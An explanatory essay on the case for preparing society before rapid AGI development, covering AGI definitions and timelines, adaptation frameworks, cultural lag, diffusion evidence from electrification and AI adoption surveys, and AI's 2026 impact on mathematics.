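# Roadmaps for Integrating Advanced AI into Society Before Rapid AGI Development

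## Background: AGI and the proposal to plan first

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Several large companies are trying to build it, and some of their leaders expect to succeed before the end of the decade. Some writers, lawmakers and AI developers think societies should first find out how AGI would fit into work, law, security and public life.

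People who make this proposal usually argue that societies should fund a serious study of how they will adopt advanced AI, and that this study and some of the preparation it recommends should come before rapid AGI development. It is possible to accept the first claim without accepting the second.

### What counts as AGI

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of AGI, and whether it is years away or already here can depend on the definition used. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND Europe, defines it as systems that "match or exceed humans at most economically useful cognitive work". This is a lower bar, because the systems need only match humans, and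 only at cognitive work, which excludes the plumbing, nursing and farm work that OpenAI's definition arguably includes.

In *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind define levels of AGI instead of a single threshold. They grade a system by how well it performs and over how wide a range of non-physical tasks. An "Emerging" AGI equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, an "Expert" one the 90th and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th. The top level is "Superhuman". The grade depends on performance on most tasks, so excelling at a few does not raise it. Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of September 2023 as Emerging.

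Suppose a company releases a system that does most kinds of desk work, such as accounting, translation and paralegal work, about as well as the average person in each job. Someone still has to check its output, and it cannot do physical tasks. On the DeepMind scale this is a Competent AGI, the level that Morris and colleagues think best fits most earlier ideas of AGI. It also meets RAND Europe's definition. It does not meet OpenAI's, because it only equals people and is not highly autonomous; Morris and colleagues place OpenAI's threshold at about Virtuoso, two levels up. The AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that generality matters most, and that the chatbots of that year, though much weaker than this system, were already general enough to count as AGI.

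The definition matters to anyone who wants planning to come first, because a law against building AGI before the study is complete would forbid the imagined system under one definition and allow it under another. The DeepMind scale makes the disagreement visible, but a regulator could not adopt it as it stands. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the choice of benchmarks, the certification of results and any revision of the levels all remain tied to the laboratory that wrote the scale.

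Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use a stricter definition in *From AGI to ASI*, another Google DeepMind report. They require a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology. They also expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start, since current models already are. A society that prepares for AGI therefore has to prepare for some superhuman abilities as well.

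### Where AI stands in December 2026

Current models are extremely strong in some areas and oddly weak in others. In November 2026, AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. It was one of several major results within ten days, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). Genewein and colleagues report that in the same year AI moved Bun, a 500,000-line software project, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. They also report that it found nearly a thousand security holes in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted patches for them.

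But human researchers still choose the problems and supply the opening strategies, VentureBeat notes. In September 2026, Google DeepMind set up an institute to debate AGI. Its three directors wrote that today's systems fail at some basic tasks, but they expect those gaps to close soon. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of the directors, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, told the *Financial Times* it was too early to say AGI had arrived.

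Forecasters now expect AGI much sooner than they did a year ago. In December 2025 Negele and colleagues thought it could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. Eleven months later the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, brought its dates forward sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that in 2027 AI will likely become so good at research that a company would rather dismiss its human researchers than do without it. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Demis Hassabis, another co-founder of DeepMind, expects AGI in two to three years, in 2028 or 2029. Earlier in 2026 he had said three to five years, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

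These people are forecasting different events. Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he has proposed testing for it by training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity. Lifland and colleagues' 2027 date is for automating AI research. Negele and colleagues suggest that this could well be the first of four milestones, followed by the automation of desk-based science, then of cognitive work in general, and finally of all work, including physical work. A 2027 date for automated AI research and a 2029 date for AGI could therefore both be right.

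Company leaders have obvious reasons to sound confident, so it seems fair to discount their forecasts, though probably only a little. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored the forecasts of the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events) and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to take between six and 18. If Hassabis's window stretched by the same factor of up to three, AGI could come as late as 2035. That extrapolation is crude, and a good record over 18 months is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive.

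Lifland and colleagues also make their forecast conditional on there being no substantial, deliberate slowdown in development. The ordering claim calls for such a slowdown.

### Two arguments that society is not ready

Paul Duignan (2026), in *Chapter 8 AGI-ism* of his book *Surfing AI*, starts from the view that AGI either exists or very nearly does, and asks whether building it was sensible. He calls the belief that AGI or superintelligence is worth building while societies stay organised as they are "AGI-ism". To show how odd he finds this belief, he imagines lions, the top predators where they live, deciding to create an intelligence greater than the average lion's. They are also building robot lions stronger than themselves, and plan to put the new intelligence in them. Some of the lions who know most about the work say it is dangerous. Duignan thinks the other lions would want robust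 assurances before the work continued, and that the project would make sense only if the lions were confident they could manage it.

He accepts that developing AGI could make sense in an "AI-ready" society, because people might be able to use it responsibly. He thinks almost everyone would agree that present societies are far from ready. He wants AI researchers, politicians and citizens to urgently discuss what readiness would look like, among other questions, perhaps in citizens' assemblies. He wants this partly because he objects that a small group is remaking everyone's world without consulting them.

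The lion story is good at shifting the burden of proof, because most people who hear it will feel that the builders owe the other lions an explanation. But it leaves out two things that make the human case hard. The lions have no rivals, so they don't have to worry that somebody else will get the robots if they hold back. They also gain only stronger and cleverer lions from the project, while people hope for new medicines and scientific discoveries from AGI. Anyone who thinks that competition or lost benefits are decisive can accept Duignan's conclusion about the lions and still build AGI.

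The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, had reached the firmer conclusion a year earlier that nobody should build AGI for now. By AGI he means a system that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, at levels that match or exceed the most capable people. He thinks this combination would let machines replace people wholesale. He wants governments to "close the Gates" to AGI by capping the computing power used to train or run an AI system, and by holding the developers of such systems strictly liable for the harm they do. Companies would keep building what he calls Tool AI, which can be very powerful as long as it does not have all three properties at once.

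In the chapter *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, Aguirre argues that society is not ready for AGI. He says it would disrupt work far faster than society could adjust, concentrate economic and political power in a few companies, and fill public debate with convincing fakes. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but this would not prevent job losses or concentrated power, which result from customers using the product as its maker intends. Aguirre thinks humanity might find ways to adapt, "but only with much more time". He accepts that people may eventually choose to build AGI, once they have the scientific understanding and governance to do so safely.

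Duignan and Aguirre agree that society is unready but disagree on most of what follows from that, partly because they define AGI differently. Duignan counts any AI as smart as people across the domains of human intelligence, so he thinks developers have more or less made their mistake already and everyone else has to catch up. Aguirre's definition requires AI to match the best humans and act autonomously, so he can still propose preventing it. Duignan therefore wants public deliberation, which he accepts might end with the public embracing AGI on certain conditions, while Aguirre wants legal limits on computing power before AGI arrives.

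Duignan and Aguirre also mean different things by "ready". Duignan worries that people cannot be certain of controlling these systems, but he hopes an AI-ready society could use them responsibly. Aguirre believes nobody knows how to control such AI, so in his view a country could retrain its workers and modernise its courts and still not be ready to build AGI. Someone more hopeful about control could agree with everything Aguirre writes about adaptation but want a much shorter delay.

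Unlike the other two, Negele and colleagues are mainly asking for a study. They recommend that the President of the European Commission order an AGI Preparedness Report, modeled on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. The report would set out how Europe can profit from AGI without losing its independence, how European institutions and societies can prepare for rapid change, and how Europe can help keep the world stable. This is almost purely the funding claim. The study would be worth having whether or not anyone slowed down, and Negele and colleagues want Europe to strengthen its own position in the AI industry in the meantime.

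### The argument in four premises

The full case for planning first needs more than the observation that society is unready. It has four premises:

1. Institutions adapt more slowly than AI advances.
2. People can usefully study the effects of AGI in advance, and societies spend too little on doing so.
3. The time gained by waiting is worth the benefits that waiting delays.
4. Governments and companies can pace AI development, which means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance without necessarily stopping.

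The funding claim rests mainly on premise 2. It fails if nobody can learn anything useful about the effects of AGI before it exists, or if enough people are already paid to try. Slow institutions make the study more urgent, but a modest study could be worth funding even if institutions were fairly quick. Doubts about pacing do little to weaken the funding claim and may even strengthen it, since a society that cannot choose when AGI arrives has more reason to think about it beforehand.

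The funding claim does not depend on AGI arriving soon either. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Even if the best models never improved again, ordinary firms would be able to afford work that only the richest laboratories can afford now, and someone would have to work out how that would affect jobs, courts and security.

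The ordering claim needs all four premises. If institutions could keep pace with AI, nobody would need the extra time. If people learned nothing by studying in advance, they would have little use for that time. If the lost cures and growth from a delay outweighed the harm it prevented, the delay would not be worthwhile, however well people used it. And if competition makes pacing impossible, the claim describes something desirable that no one can bring about, even though some company heads, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, have called for a slower pace.

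An argument with four necessary premises can be unlikely to hold even if each premise is likely. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all four were true would be only 41 per cent. These premises are not independent, because each is a matter of degree and meeting one can make another harder to meet. Slower institutions need a longer delay, which has greater downsides and is harder for rival companies and countries to keep to. The ordering claim therefore requires a delay that is long enough for the preparation to help, short enough for the benefits to outweigh the downsides, and acceptable to the competitors. If institutions need ten years and the competitors will hold back for one, a supporter of the ordering claim has to show that one year of preparation would do enough good to justify the wait.

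## What it means to integrate AI into society

Integration means that people adopt a technology while laws, institutions, jobs and habits change to fit it. A change "fits" if it settles the practical questions that using the technology raises, such as who is liable for mistakes and how newcomers learn the work. Sometimes the technology has to change as well. According to *Society as a laboratory to experiment with new technologies*, technology and society need to be "mutually adapted", which may require new kinds of organisation and regulation.

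A hospital that buys an AI system to read scans and starts using it has adopted the system. Once most other hospitals have done the same, the system has diffused. The system is aligned if it does what its makers and users intend, and the hospital is resilient if it can keep treating patients when the system fails. Integration includes settling who is responsible for a missed tumour, whether insurers will pay for a scan that no doctor looked at, and how trainees will learn to read scans when the system reads them first. These questions can remain open even when all the earlier conditions are met.

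The new arrangements also have to last. *From theory to 'measurement' in complex interventions*, a paper on health care, describes a theory that distinguishes putting a practice into action, making it part of everyday work, and "integration", which means keeping it going within an organisation. If a hospital tries a practice but drops it when the manager who championed it leaves, the hospital has put the practice into action without integrating it.

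### Adoption and diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages. "Invention" is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. "Innovation" is the development of products that use them. "Adoption" is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a product, and "diffusion" is the wider social process through which adoption rises.

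In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives an example of each stage and a way to measure it. Researchers can measure a language model with benchmarks, an AI code editor by testing how much it helps programmers, and early use, such as individuals making simple apps, with surveys. For the last stage, in which society adapts, he proposes economic indicators. A model passing the bar exam is therefore evidence about invention, and we learn little from it about whether law firms can use the model, let alone whether courts are ready for it.

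Narayanan and Kapoor add that the diffusion of a very disruptive technology may require changes to firms, norms and laws, so the late part of their diffusion stage is close to integration. It is still worth having separate words, because use can spread without those changes. Factory owners who switched to electric power at first gained little from it. The gains came once they had redesigned their buildings around production lines, given workers more autonomy and changed how they hired and trained people. Electricity had diffused to these factories before their owners integrated it. (Narayanan and Kapoor also take this history as evidence that AI will diffuse slowly, which is a separate claim.)

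Other writers use "diffusion" for something that happens much earlier. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, the source of the framework below, a capability diffuses when it becomes available to users. By that definition, a chatbot released worldwide has diffused the same day. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree, arguing in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "deployment is not diffusion". They point out that almost a year after "thinking" models came to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 per cent of users used one on any given day.

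Adoption figures can mislead in the same way. The guide cites an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors said they used AI, but this included software that transcribes dictated notes. Only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent a year earlier. A government that measured integration by the headline figure would greatly overestimate how much its hospitals had changed.

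### Alignment and resilience

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as an AI system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Integration also depends on everything around the system, so a system can be aligned but not integrated, or the reverse.

People can sometimes integrate a system that behaves imperfectly by putting checks around it. The stock market's Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, led to new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically. These curbs didn't depend on improving the trading programs themselves. But the more a system can do without people noticing, the less such checks can make up for bad behaviour. Anyone who shares Aguirre's view that nobody knows how to control AGI will think that safe integration has to wait for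 alignment.

Bengio and colleagues define resilience as a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to the shocks and harms that AI brings. For job losses, unemployment insurance would help people absorb the shock, and lifelong learning would help them adapt. Resilience is mostly about handling harm, but integration also includes the decisions people have to make when AI works well. For example, a hospital whose AI scanner works perfectly still has to decide what its radiologists should do.

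### Adapting to a given level of AI

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers the most useful framework for working out which changes a society needs. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI while holding fixed which capabilities exist and how widely they have diffused. It describes a chain of five steps: somebody develops a capability, it diffuses, somebody uses it in a way that could cause harm, an initial harm occurs, and further damage (the "impact") follows.

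Society can intervene before each step. Interventions before development or diffusion are "capability-modifying". For example, a company might decide not to build a dangerous system, or release it only to selected customers. The other three kinds of intervention are forms of adaptation. Avoidance makes the harmful use less likely, defence makes that use less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage if it succeeds.

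One of their examples is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends personalised emails to trick particular people into giving access to a computer system. In this case, the criminal uses a general-purpose AI model to write emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The initial harm occurs when the criminal gets into the company's files. The impact comes later, when a foreign state buys the files, copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses, and people die as a result.

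To avoid the attack, the company can make its staff's names and contact details harder to find. Governments can also threaten phishers with punishment. Bernardi and colleagues count this threat as avoidance because it is meant to deter phishers before they attack.

To defend itself, the company assumes the emails will arrive anyway. It can train staff to recognise them and install software that flags suspicious messages. It can also restrict the most sensitive files to a few people, who need a colleague's approval to open them.

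Remedy means limiting the harm if the thief gets in. The company can keep false documents on its servers to mislead whoever buys the stolen files. Because weapons are hard to copy from documents alone, the government can also make it less attractive for people with the necessary know-how to work for the foreign state.

None of these measures changes the AI model. Narayanan and Kapoor use phishing to explain why that matters. When someone asks a model for a persuasive email, the request doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or fraud, and a model that refused every such request would be useless to honest businesses. Bernardi and colleagues add that people can often remove a model's safeguards cheaply, and that more and more developers can afford to train a capable model. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the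 same performance for a tenth of that. Bernardi and colleagues still consider capability-modifying measures crucial, and they worry that readers will take their paper as a case for neglecting them.

The funding claim and the ordering claim differ in whether they take the level of AI as given. Bernardi and colleagues take it as given when they study how society can adapt, and the funding claim requires little more than that kind of study. Under the ordering claim, governments and companies would have to change the level of AI, or at least its timing, so that people can adapt first. In the framework's terms, this pacing is a capability-modifying intervention whose purpose is adaptation. Bernardi and colleagues endorse a mild version when they recommend that companies widen access to their best systems in stages to give society more time, but they do not argue for holding back AGI.

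To choose among interventions, they propose a cycle of three steps that society repeats continually:

1. Identify, forecast and assess the risks.
2. Identify possible responses and assess them.
3. Put the best ones in place and measure whether they work.

In the phishing case, a government would start by collecting evidence, such as safety tests from before a model's release and reports of break-ins from afterwards. It would then compare possible responses by their cost-effectiveness and effect on useful activity. Requiring a colleague's approval for every file would stop some thieves but slow down every engineer. After choosing a measure, the government would check whether fewer attacks succeeded and extend, change or drop it. Some good responses may not exist yet, just as airbags did not exist when cars first became dangerous. Others may exist for a long time before anyone uses them. Bernardi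 and colleagues note that measures to reduce smoking came decades after people widely understood its effects.

The cycle is a sensible way to deal with dangers that people can name, but it covers only part of integration. Bernardi and colleagues deliberately set aside the other half of adaptation, which is seizing the benefits. They also trace one chain of harm at a time, while Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) warn in the *Singapore Consensus* that disruption from AI may come as a cascade of different harms. Bengio and colleagues give the example of Hurricane Sandy, which hit New York in 2012. The airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work. An airport with an excellent plan for its own runways could still have had these delays, so somebody has to look at how the separate plans depend on one another.

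### Three hard cases

A tool can be fully integrated into society without a law of its own if existing laws already cover its use. Spreadsheets spread through offices without a dedicated law because the ordinary rules on contracts, fraud and accounting already dealt with wrong figures. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about AI, noting that most high-risk sectors have heavy regulation that applies whether or not anyone uses AI.

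Existing law sometimes gives no clear answer. Narayanan and Kapoor say this was true of small drones in the United States until 2016, when the Federal Aviation Administration set clear rules. The numbers of registered drones and certified pilots then rose rapidly, so the lack of clear rules had apparently been limiting drone use as well as leaving people unsure of their duties.

The Dutch research organisation TNO has a scale for judging such cases. *Societal Embeddedness Level* sets it beside the usual scale of technical readiness because "application is not the same as embedding". The method scores a technology on four dimensions, and *Bridging Social and Technical Sciences* explains that the overall level is the lowest of the four scores. If the same rule covered laws, institutions, jobs and habits, the drones of 2015 would score low however many people flew them. The rule seems right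 for deciding what to fix next, but it is too harsh as a measure of progress, because a society that had changed everything except one law would score no better than one that had changed nothing.

Suppose an AI system reviews contracts exactly as a law firm's partners want, and the firm stops hiring the junior lawyers who used to learn their trade by doing this work. Narayanan and Kapoor define a misaligned system as one that acts against the intent of its developer or user, so by their definition this one is aligned. They list job losses separately as a systemic risk, a category of risks that arise when people and organisations use AI to advance their own interests. Bengio and colleagues allow a broader reading, in which a system can be aligned with society as a whole. But even a model aligned with society could do little here, because no single contract review does any damage. If thousands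 of firms make the same reasonable decision, hardly anyone will be learning to be a senior lawyer.

Integration has failed in this case because training has not changed to fit the tool. Firms could pay trainees to practise on old contracts and compare their answers with the tool's, without giving juniors their old tasks back. But a firm that pays for this may lose its trainees to a rival that doesn't, so firms probably have to act together or a government has to make them do it. Bernardi and colleagues mention that compensation could in principle leave people who lose their jobs financially better off, but it would not teach anyone to judge a contract.

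Waiting would make the shortage of senior lawyers harder to fix, because those who could teach will retire. The shortage might not matter if AI soon does the senior work too, as someone who expects rapid progress might argue, but clients would then have to trust legal advice that fewer and fewer people could check.

A country that keeps AI out of its power stations and ministries is resilient in one respect, since no failure of its own AI systems can stop them. But it has not integrated AI, because integration requires use. Societies do sometimes refuse a technology on a large scale. Narayanan and Kapoor recall the backlash against nuclear power, which severely limited the technology in many countries.

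A country that refuses AI still has to adapt to its use elsewhere, such as in phishing emails sent from abroad, and must do so without AI tools for its own defence. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, distinguish "coping capacity", which helps a society respond to a shock and recover in its immediate aftermath, from "adaptive capacity", which helps it plan and adjust over the longer term. They see a tension between the two, because coping tends to preserve the existing system, while adapting can mean replacing it. A country that refused AI might cope well for years while becoming less able to adapt, because few of its people would understand the technology.

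A society can integrate AI while refusing particular uses of it. A 2023 bill in the United States Senate proposed human oversight of any decision to launch nuclear weapons. A country that uses AI widely but doesn't let it launch nuclear weapons has made a rule that fits the technology. Aguirre's plan to forgo AGI and keep Tool AI takes the same approach on a much larger scale.

### An end state or a continuing capacity

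Integration can also go badly. Cities made room for the car, but Narayanan and Kapoor note that in its early decades people did not hold manufacturers responsible for safety. Bernardi and colleagues credit speed limits and safety campaigns with part of the later fall in pedestrian deaths. Safe integration therefore also requires the new arrangements to keep harm acceptably low.

It is less clear whether the phrase describes a condition that society reaches or something it keeps doing. Duignan's "AI-ready society" sounds like an end state. If it is, a roadmap can list the laws, training schemes and safeguards that society needs, set a date for each, and end when they are all in place. This suits the ordering claim well, because everyone can see when the wait is over. But the list can cover only what its writers foresee, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that the spread of AI companions, chatbots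 that people treat as friends or partners, surprised most observers. The technology also keeps changing, so a society that had finished its list for chatbots would need another for AI agents, which act with little or no supervision.

Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it can keep carrying out their three-step cycle well, however AI changes. A roadmap based on this definition would put less emphasis on predicting particular harms and more on people who can test AI systems, offices that collect accident reports, and authorities that can change rules quickly. The capacity a society needs depends on how fast AI changes. A government that needs five years to complete the cycle can manage a technology that changes every ten years, but it will fall steadily further behind one that changes every year. Slowing AI development and speeding up government are therefore partial substitutes.

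This reading is more realistic, but it makes the ordering claim harder to state. The capacity to adapt has no natural endpoint, so a rule to "wait until society can adapt" could postpone AGI forever, or a government in a hurry could declare the condition already met. People who want the study to come first would have to say how much capacity they require and how to measure it.

A roadmap can use both readings if it specifies which systems each one applies to. For AI that people can already describe, it can reasonably promise an end state, such as settled rules on liability for AI-read scans by a certain year. Nobody can yet list what later systems will require, so a roadmap can only make sure that somebody will be able to when the time comes. The two also need different budgets, because a government can pay for the scan rules once but has to keep paying every year for people to revise them,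 including years when nothing seems to be going wrong.

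## Does society adapt more slowly than AI advances?

The case for planning starts from the premise that institutions adapt more slowly than AI advances. Sociologists have debated a more general version of this claim for a century. In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn proposed that laws, customs and institutions tend to change later than the machines and other material conditions they deal with. He called this delay "cultural lag".

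Ogburn's most detailed example is compensation for industrial accidents. When most Americans farmed or made things by hand, work accidents were rare, and an injured worker could sue a careless employer. Powered machinery made accidents common, but an employer could still avoid paying by showing, for instance, that a fellow worker had caused the injury. Ogburn judged that by some point between 1850 and 1870 the country needed compensation laws, which pay injured workers almost automatically. No state had a general one in force before 1910, so he put the lag at about half a century. He also estimated, very roughly, that 300,000 men died in industrial accidents between 1870 and 1910. He thought earlier laws would have prevented some of those deaths by giving employers a reason to make work safer.

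Germany already had a workers' compensation scheme by 1884, but American states were slow to agree on adopting one. Most state legislatures met only every two years, and the workers who needed the change had to persuade people who faced no risk themselves and might have to pay. Once enough of those people agreed, states acted quickly, and 40 had laws in force by 1920.

The same mechanism could operate with AI. Companies improve their models more or less continuously by spending more on computing and research, and they don't need society's agreement for each improvement. Legislatures, universities and professional bodies change their rules in steps, and can take each step only when enough people agree to it. Their rules fall behind as AI improves between steps, and they fall further behind if AI progress speeds up but rule changes don't.

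*Theoretical inertia in American sociology* recounts that critics called cultural lag subjective. In Ogburn's own example, the starting date of the lag depends on how many accidents he thought justified a law. Anyone who says that governments are five years behind AI has to make a similar judgement. Briggle and Mitcham add in *Cultural Lag* that culture sometimes changes first, and that talk of "catching up" treats people as if they had no choice about the pace. They cite the writer Alvin Toffler, who in 1970 wanted societies to speed up some changes and slow down others. Integrating advanced AI into society before rapid AGI development is a proposal of that kind.

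### Why lawmakers fall behind

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, thinks American lawmakers are in the position Ogburn described. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to greet another tree. Four years earlier, he writes, AI models could hardly program, and now they do most of the programming at the leading AI companies. Congress can take several years to pass a single law. He accepts that legislatures are often slow for good reasons, since governments have grave powers and should not use them hastily.

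Amodei attributes some of the delay to uncertainty, which wasn't a factor in Ogburn's example. By 1900 everyone could see the injured workers, but in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew quite what form the dangers of AI would take. A detailed safety law might have made companies do pointless paperwork while missing the main risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws that make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, including one in California in 2025. Amodei now wants compulsory outside testing of the most capable models, and wants the government to be able to block their release, as it can with aircraft. He worries that policymakers' actions are "at least a year out of step" with the technology.

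Amodei has a commercial interest in the rules he is discussing, and his expectation of extremely powerful AI within a year or two is a forecast. But his own examples make his complaint about timing easy to check. California passed its law about three years after ChatGPT appeared, which is very quick compared with Ogburn's half-century. The law was also modest, and Amodei says the risks outgrew it within months.

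In medicine, Amodei worries instead that slow regulators would delay the benefits of AI. A new drug typically spends seven to eight years in the American or European approval process, and he expects AI to produce many more candidates than regulators can handle. Patients can't get a drug until regulators approve it, whereas Anthropic and its competitors could release their models without waiting for Congress.

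### Why diffusion may be slow enough

Narayanan and Kapoor would say that Amodei is focusing on the wrong rate of change. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they expect the transformative effects of AI to take decades, because a more capable model changes little until people have built products with it and reorganised their work around them. If they are right, institutions only have to keep up with diffusion, which is much slower than the growth of capability.

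They think a different factor slows each stage. One is safety, for which Prospect gives the example of hospitals, where the two have studied trials of AI that predicts medical conditions. Another is the time users need to learn a tool and organisations need to change their routines. Regulation and the need for collective action can cause much longer delays. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* cites air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the costs of not replacing it are enormous.

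A better model does not remove these brakes, because they lie outside the model. A lawyer who can draft a claim in a minute still has to wait for a court date. Narayanan and Kapoor extend the argument to AI that improves itself, which would still have to get past hospitals, courts and regulators. This is their boldest claim, and they concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if such AI arrives. That concession matters more now than it did in 2025, because the AI Futures Project expects AI to take over AI research in 2027.

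They think that getting the benefits of AI will take hard work and painful choices, so it would be unfair to read them as telling governments to relax. Their argument about slow diffusion also applies mainly to jobs and the economy. For the danger of misuse, they rely on a separate argument about resilience, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Governments have to invest heavily in defences, it warns, or they may be forced into harsher and less effective measures later.

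### The evidence from electricity

The best-known historical evidence for slow diffusion comes from the electrification of factories. *The Dynamo & the Computer* (David, 1990) reports that electric motors provided less than 5 per cent of the mechanical drive in American factories in 1899 and took roughly two more decades to pass half. The large gain in productivity came in the early 1920s, about 40 years after the first power station opened.

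The gains came only with the factory redesign that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Under steam, one engine turned long shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. At first, owners replaced only the engine. To arrange the building around the work, they had to give each machine its own motor, which meant abandoning plants that still worked well. The economist Paul David, quoted in Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, explains that this was not profitable. Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) dates the transition to 1880–1930 and finds that the energy savings mattered less than the extra output factories got from the same capital and labour.

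Like electricity, AI clearly requires firms to reorganise work. But they mostly don't have to wait for old plants to wear out, because an office worker can use a new model on the day of its release with the computer already on the desk. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant access has removed one obstacle, but they think it has made diffusion only slightly faster. They may be too cautious, given how much of electricity's delay David attributes to old plants. AI will probably need less than 40 years to have a comparable effect, though we can't tell from the history of electricity how much less.

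*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, makes the more basic objection that even if AI's effects are gradual at first, this would not show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. The objection is logically correct, but it gives no reason to expect a sudden change at any particular time.

Ogburn's accident figures also show that a society may not adapt even when technology spreads slowly. Machinery and electric power spread through American industry over several decades, so the states had plenty of time to pass compensation laws. For more than 20 of those years, they had a German example to copy. They still didn't pass the laws, and workers went on bearing most of the cost of their injuries.

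### What adoption figures can measure

Figures on AI use fit the slow-diffusion view fairly well if trying AI is counted separately from depending on it. In an early example from Narayanan's slides for the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, about 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but it was used in only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours.

More recent figures for researchers show a similar gap. PolicyViz's *Many Researchers Use AI. Most Want Their Professional Associations to Help* (2026) cites an Anthropic survey of 1,260 social scientists from February and March 2026. More than 80 per cent had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20 per cent had adopted coding agents, which can write and run programs and could change their work the most. The gap exists even though social scientists work at computers and analyse data for a living, so one would expect them to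 be ahead of most other workers.

A critic of the slow-diffusion view could reply that one in five is a lot for such a tool, and that these users may now produce far more than their colleagues. The survey can't settle this because it counts users and doesn't measure what they do with the tool.

Counting users makes sense for measuring average wages or productivity. A factory without electric motors got no extra output from them, and a firm that doesn't use AI won't get more productive from it. But a few users can greatly affect people who have never used the technology. Amodei's main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities, he says, disrupted cybersecurity around the world. A bank has to protect itself against such a model whether or not its own staff use AI, even if only a few criminals or AI agents are attacking it.

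The number of users is also a poor guide to discoveries, because a theorem has to be proved only once, whereas every factory had to install its own motors.

### Mathematics in 2026

In early 2026 many mathematicians had good reasons to feel secure about AI. The theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity (2026) quoted Martin Hairer, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal, as saying that mathematics was "quite 'safe'" because he had seen no plausible case of a language model having a genuinely new idea. The blog agreed in February, comparing AI to an early-career graduate student, but warned that this could change quickly.

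By September OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In November the Riemann hypothesis was proved. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026) describes how Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, worked with Claude for about six weeks to prove a more general statement that implies the hypothesis. Only a month before the proof, the Fields medallist Terence Tao had guessed that people and AI would settle the hypothesis together around 2050.

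The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Lean's users compiled it independently and confirmed that it was correct, but mathematicians had not yet worked out what it meant. At almost the same time, AI upended the work of an Italian mathematician who did not need to use it himself to be affected. He had studied the hypothesis on his own for nearly 12 years, and he rushed out an unfinished manuscript.

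#### The survey of young mathematicians

Three mathematics graduate students at MIT asked their peers how they were coping with AI. They planned a small questionnaire to inform a letter to their department, but it spread to nearly 60 institutions. They received 268 anonymous responses from graduate students and postdocs, who work on short research contracts after their doctorates and usually hope for a permanent post. Nearly 70 per cent said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics, and more than three-quarters felt that the speed of AI was reducing their motivation. According to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026), 76.3 per cent expected to have more trouble getting an academic job.

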